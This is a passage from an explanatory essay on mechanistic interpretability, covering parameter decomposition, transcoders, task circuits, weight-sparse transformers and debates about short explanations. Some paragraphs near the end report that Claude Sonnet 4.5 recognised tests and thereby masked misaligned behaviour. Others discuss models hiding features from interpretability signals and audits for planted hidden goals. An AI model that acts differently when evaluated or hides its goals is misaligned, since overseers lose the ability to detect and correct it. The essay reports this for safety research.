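Some limit is plausible in theory. In a forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a commenter objected that superposition should make the circuits add up to more than the network's weights. The reply was that superposition can pack more variables into the activations than there are dimensions, but there can't be more circuits than weights. The number of weights also doesn't grow as we collect more text, which removes one reason the best dictionary width had no limit.

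This is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can have a natural size, but it comes from one language model, with similar observations on toy networks and a smaller model. Even the smallest run had 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used. The number used could still depend on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Raising that penalty in the 2025 version of the method did produce something like splitting, which Braun and colleagues later traced to a mathematical bug that allowed negative importances.

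The subcomponents vary much more between runs than their number does. Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the vectors that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81.

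This weakens another piece of evidence against splitting. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of latents for per-layer transcoders. But if subcomponents often have no close match in another run, few will have more than one. Braun and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the network could determine how many parts a decomposition has without determining which parts they are.

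Circuits that are always active pose another difficulty. A commenter on the announcement of VPD worried that the method depends on each part mattering on few tokens, while the most important circuits may be active on many. Braun and colleagues replied that it can find parts that are always active, such as the pair for previous tokens, but that separating many circuits in one layer would be hard if all of them were in use on every token. Description length doesn't help separate them either, because naming a part that is always in use takes no bits, however many circuits it contains.

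### Transcoders with the same training objective

Braun and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while ordinary transcoders train to reproduce each layer's output, so some of the advantage could come from the training objective.

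To check, they also trained transcoders on the final predictions. Each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats per token. It gives the best result for the transcoders tested in the way they were trained.

| | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
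|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's clear advantage disappears because a transcoder tested under its training conditions can do as well or better, although it does very badly under the other conditions. Braun and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the layers. That seems right, and it makes VPD's consistency a strength. But the comparison is now evidence that VPD is more faithful to the original computation, not that it needs fewer parts for the same accuracy.

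The subcomponents are also about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. In the test, a language model had to find the one text out of five that didn't activate the unit. VPD reached this level only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, a change that barely affects the loss. These comparisons don't include pruned neurons, which are also a rank-one decomposition and did well against transcoders in larger models.

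### What has to be stored

An MLP subcomponent has 3,840 numbers and an attention subcomponent has 1,536. The paper doesn't state these counts, but they follow from the sizes it gives.

| Part | Numbers stored | Relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 original matrices | 28.3 million | 1 |
| All 38,912 subcomponents | 121 million | 4.3 |
| The 9,972 live subcomponents | 19 to 37 million | 0.7 to 1.3 |
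| The remainder | 28.3 million | 1 |
| The causal-importance network | 539 million | 19 |

The range for live subcomponents reflects uncertainty about how many belong to attention and how many to the MLP layers. If the whole model has the same proportions as the second layer, for which the paper gives separate figures, the total is about 28 million, almost exactly the size of the original. This is far smaller relative to the original than the large transcoders, which had at least 17 times as many weights as what they explained. The precision argument could shorten the description further. An average live subcomponent matters on 2% of tokens, so each of its numbers would need about three fewer bits than a weight that matters on every token.

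A description this short must leave out the dead subcomponents and the remainder, so it has some error. Including the remainder would make the weights exact, but would add as many numbers as the original matrices contain. The decomposition also doesn't cover the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back, which hold the other 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters.

The largest item by far is the causal-importance network, which is eight times the size of the language model. Training it took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the subcomponents as the actual decomposition and this network as an auxiliary model. Whether to count it depends on the claim. If the claim is that the weights are a sum of about 10,000 simple matrices, the causal-importance network was only a tool for finding them, and the receiver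 doesn't need it.

If the claim is that each token needs only 205 of those matrices, the receiver has to know which 205. The sender could list them at 1,440 bits per token, or send the causal-importance network, which takes 4.3 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. Listing is therefore shorter for fewer than about 3 million tokens. The receiver could also search for a small sufficient set by trying out masks, which takes few bits but a lot of computation. The causal-importance network is part of any explanation that uses VPD to replace the original model with a few active parts per token, under the same rule that counted the encoders of transcoders.

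It can't do this job on its own either, because the original model has to run first to supply its activations at every layer. It also processes the text in both directions, while the language model uses only earlier tokens.

Whether a subcomponent matters can depend on more than its own activation, which is all the information that the tiny networks in the stochastic method received. One query subcomponent in the second layer is strongly active on most forms of verbs like "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier, because its activation has no effect without a matching key to attend to. Predicting importance therefore requires some knowledge of how the parts interact, and in VPD that knowledge is inside a large network that nobody has interpreted. A much smaller network might be enough if a subcomponent mattered whenever its own activation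 was large.

### Short weights and short computations

Researchers want a short description of the network's computation, but Braun and colleagues admit that a short description of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy" for this. The main reason is that each neuron applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. If two subcomponents contribute $a$ and $b$ to the same neuron, its output is $\sigma(a+b)$, which generally differs from $\sigma(a)+\sigma(b)$. Someone who understands each subcomponent separately may therefore still not know what they do together, and even an exact bit count would be the same whether they interact simply or in a complicated way.

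Braun and colleagues' diagrams of influence between subcomponents leave the same gap. They show roughly how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. An early look at how subcomponents combine inside neurons suggests that they interact more simply than they could have, which Braun and colleagues call encouraging but far from definitive. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and no reason to think that low rank and infrequent use are the best substitutes for one.

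## Whether useful explanations must compress the whole network

Parameter decomposition yields a short list of parts for each input, but researchers usually want to learn something from the list that also holds for other inputs. They disagree about what this takes. Some want the explanations of single inputs and tasks to combine into one account of the whole network, preferably one much shorter than the network. Others accept a long or incomplete explanation if it answers their question.

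### Whether local explanations add up

Braun and colleagues want to start from single inputs, combine their explanations into accounts of narrow behaviours such as closing brackets, and eventually reverse-engineer the whole model. Suppose that the components in a set $S_1$ are enough to produce the right output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ are enough for $x_2$. If $f(x \mid S)$ is the output of a network built only from the components in $S$, the two explanations combine properly when

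$$f(x_1 \mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_1 \mid S_1) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_2 \mid S_1\cup S_2)\approx f(x_2 \mid S_2).$$

Adding the components that matter for one input must not change the output on another. A lookup table with one component per input fails this condition, because keeping the components for two inputs at once changes the output on both.

Labels that each work on part of the data can also fail to combine into an explanation of all of it. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that is active on academic citations and Korean text. "Detects citations" may be a good explanation of it on English papers, and "detects Korean" on Korean news, but we can't work out from these labels what the neuron contributes to a citation in a Korean paper. In a comment on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a mathematician raised the more general worry that small subsets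 might cover all the relevant data, each with its own valid explanation, even though no explanation is valid for all of them together. Nobody seems to know whether this is true of language models.

Explanations combined across tokens also get long quickly. The decomposition by Braun and colleagues uses 205 of its 9,972 live subcomponents on an average token. If all were equally common and each token used them independently, ten tokens would need about 1,900 different subcomponents, and a hundred would need about 8,700. Real text reuses the common ones, so the true totals are lower, but explaining one page of text could still involve a large part of the network.

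It's unclear how strictly the condition has to hold. A long adversarial search finds harmful combinations that make the decomposition fail, but Braun and colleagues don't know whether explanations must be that robust to be combined. They think the supposedly inactive circuits do contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is far shorter, mostly faithful, and usually worth the loss of faithfulness. A more direct test would be to take the union of the explanations for two inputs, then ten, then a hundred, and measure how fast the error grows.

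On the other view, an explanation is like an encyclopedia or a large codebase. People routinely look up one article or fix one function without reading the rest, so total length hardly matters as long as they can find the relevant part. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) accept something like this for their own method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They expect the method to produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviours, and think people may need automated tools to make sense of them.

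Another commenter on Gao's essay considered but rejected this position. A person might keep in mind only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer she would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which requires knowledge of the rest of the network. Programmers have a partial solution to the same problem. Most programming languages prevent distant code from changing a function's local variables, and a text search finds nearly every place that calls the function. A neural network has no such rules, since every layer reads from and adds to the same activation vector. The comparison with a codebase therefore works only where someone has checked that the pieces don't interfere, which is roughly what Braun and colleagues' condition requires.

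### Circuits for a task and graphs for a prompt

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether a task has a stable circuit that someone could look up. The study covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, and five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers ranked a model's units by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the units that were in the top 10% for at least half of its examples.

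They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. *Specificity* is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers zero its own circuit than when they zero another task's. They repeated everything with two kinds of unit and two ranking methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

| Property | Ranking method | Attention heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
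|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, percentage points | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity, percentage points | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers are consistent largely because most tasks use the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 units shared by all six circuits are MLP layers. Removing one task's circuit therefore hurts performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they change from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

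A neuron-level account of a task therefore needs a long description. Listing a tenth of the 229,376 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B takes up to 108,000 bits. If the same neurons mattered every time, a sender could transmit the list once for all 1,000 examples, but with 4% consistency the sender has to transmit most of it again for each example.

The 10% cut-off probably makes neurons look less consistent than they are. It keeps about 23,000 neurons per example in this model, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger one. Most of the 23,000 may have tiny effects, in which case their ranking would be close to chance. Removing the neurons that do recur lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of other neurons, by a difference of about half the original accuracy. Still, neurons were far less consistent than heads and layers at every cut-off tested,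 down to the top 1%.

The disagreement between the ranking methods is harder to explain away. For the same task, the two methods find circuits of heads and layers that share only 23% of their combined units. When integrated gradients finds the circuits for two different tasks, they overlap by 56%. At this level, the choice of method affects the circuit more than the choice of task does, which is a bad sign for efforts to build an encyclopedia of circuits.

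Attribution graphs are more local still, because researchers build a new one for each prompt. Their coverage is also partial, since Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model matched the original's next token only about half the time. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warned that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Gao and colleagues add that these graphs leave attention patterns partly unexplained. A success rate of one in four is good enough for discovering mechanisms, since a failed graph mostly just takes up some of the researcher's time, but it is far too low for an account of what the model does in general.

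One circuit may at least apply to several models. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, estimate whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They alter parts of each model outside a known circuit, then check whether the altered versions of one model resemble the other model as closely as they resemble their own original. On the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, average agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. An explanation of a small Pythia model might therefore also explain larger Pythia models on this task. However, Sun and Toneva warn that a search for the circuit behind text prediction in general may return the entire model.

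### Making the network itself simpler

All of this work takes the network as it is. Gao and colleagues instead train transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The models learn to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. At equal task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, *dense* model that predicts code equally well.

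Some circuits are small enough to draw. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the second signal to the place where the string has to end. Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The average gets smaller in a long list, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistakenly close one bracket instead of two, and it does. Long lists cause the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism.

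This is about the best evidence a local explanation can have, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. They doubt they could have found some of them without a task to guide the search. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might trace it from the weights alone. The bracket circuit has 283, plus another 1,217 from parts they left out of the explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on the Alignment Forum announcement how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves much more than two neurons.

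A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the size improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

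Sparsity also saves less storage than the count of nonzero weights implies, because their positions must be recorded too. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 bits for its value. A network with 10 million nonzero weights then takes about 270 million bits, as many as a dense network with 17 million parameters at 16 bits each. The main benefit of sparsity is that each behaviour needs fewer parts.

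OpenAI's announcement describes the circuits as global because they don't depend on a particular input, but they still depend on a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has a short explanation over all the text a model was trained on, rather than on one task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

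To score a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much this reduced the damage from removing the weight everywhere. They then kept the weight only where the rule did not apply. A good rule reduces the damage by at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good rule.

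| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter have a reliable rule. But 85% or more of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule, even in these networks trained to be simple. Some of these weights have effects too small to measure, and others may make sense only as part of a group. The rules also describe only *when* a weight matters, so even a complete set would leave out what the weights do.

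### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from that December, gives several reasons. The error in dictionary learning shows no sign of going away. Networks partly compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The behaviours that now matter most occur over long chains of reasoning and tool use, where existing methods work poorly. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

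The Google DeepMind team now picks a safety problem and a measurable task that stands in for it, tries the simplest method first, and turns to complicated ones only if that fails. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough.

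In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, from the same month, Gao defends the older goal. He compares current practice to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer with false assumptions that a proper debugger would expose at once. He argues that methods that work for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future systems. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests interpretability researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones. He wants the field to reward small gains on the strict tests.

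A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that when developers optimise against an interpretability signal, they encourage the model to hide whatever the signal detects, and hoped that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by downstream metrics at all, while Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge it by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible.

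The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and wants it to continue. Gao thinks a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, may be within reach, though this is a modest target by current standards. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists both approaches among six research orientations. ARC published its collection of tiny networks partly in response to this debate. It thinks models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone fully understands one with billions.

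### Whether large models can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a large model can have a short explanation. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's working memory would have to be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, we could presumably have built a vastly smaller model. They add that compression discards unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

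The first argument is right about complete explanations. An explanation detailed enough to reproduce a model's behaviour is itself a model, and nobody expects it to be a billion times smaller than the original. Much of what a language model stores is also plain fact, such as the capitals of countries, and no theory will shorten that list much. But an explanation can be much longer than a paragraph and still much smaller than a terabyte. The argument also doesn't apply to an explanation that people consult in pieces, or to a short explanation of one behaviour. The mechanism that looks up a capital may be simple even though the list of capitals is long.

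In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more hopefully that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Even if this is true, the explanations may not be short. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

The argument about unusual cases depends on what the explanation is for. A reader can ignore the list of exceptions in a two-part code if they only want the general pattern, but not if they are worried about rare failures.

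### What different uses require

Finding unknown concepts requires the least of an explanation. Peng and colleagues point out that SAEs have mostly disappointed when the researcher names a concept in advance. On 113 classification tasks, for example, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than ordinary classifiers built on the model's activations. SAEs have done better at suggesting concepts that nobody had specified, such as headline themes that predict clicks. A researcher can check each suggestion against data, so a suggestion can be useful even if other latents in the dictionary are wrong or missing.

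Editing a model safely can require more than a local explanation. Braun and colleagues needed only a local explanation to change which emoticons their small language model predicts, which they did by rewriting one vector in one subcomponent. But such an explanation can't rule out side effects, because other behaviours may use the same subcomponent. The circuit study shows how serious this problem can be for whole heads and layers, and why smaller units are safer to change. Testing the edited model on ordinary text will reveal the common side effects.

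An audit falls in between, because positive and negative findings need different evidence. Anthropic's researchers found misaligned behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that the ordinary tests had missed. They could observe it directly after subtracting the direction, so they didn't need to know everything the direction did. If the rate of misaligned behaviour had stayed at 0%, they would have had to show that the model no longer recognised the tests at all before ruling out such behaviour, and their method removed only part of that ability.

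Ruling out a behaviour is the hardest, because it is a claim about every input and every mechanism. Without any interpretability, testing a model on three million random inputs and finding no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about one in a million. An explanation adds something only if it also limits what the model could do on untested inputs, which requires limiting what the unexplained parts can do.

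A close match between the replacement model and the original is weak evidence that the explanation leaves out nothing important. Bushnaq, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, has argued that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could still leave many of the most common predictions roughly right. Suppose that a model has a dangerous behaviour on one token in 10,000, and that the explanation misses it so badly that the KL divergence there is 10 nats. This raises the average KL divergence by only 0.001 nats. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionary, which is fairly good, adds about 80 times as much to the loss.

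Partial methods can still support a weaker claim if researchers know how often the methods miss things. Google DeepMind's examples of good test tasks include an exercise in which some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Suppose auditors find 90% of such goals, and we think a new model has a 10% chance of having one. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. That result is useful, but it depends on real hidden goals being as easy to find as the planted ones.

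Stronger claims need an argument that covers the whole network, but the argument doesn't have to be short. A proof about every possible input can be enormous as long as a computer can check it, like the brute-force proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Length becomes a problem when the check takes too long or a person has to judge whether the argument addresses the right question. For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest saving effort by training a sparse counterpart only on an important kind of data, such as prompts that involve deception, and using it in a safety case. This could show how the model handles those prompts, but it would miss behaviour triggered by inputs outside that data.
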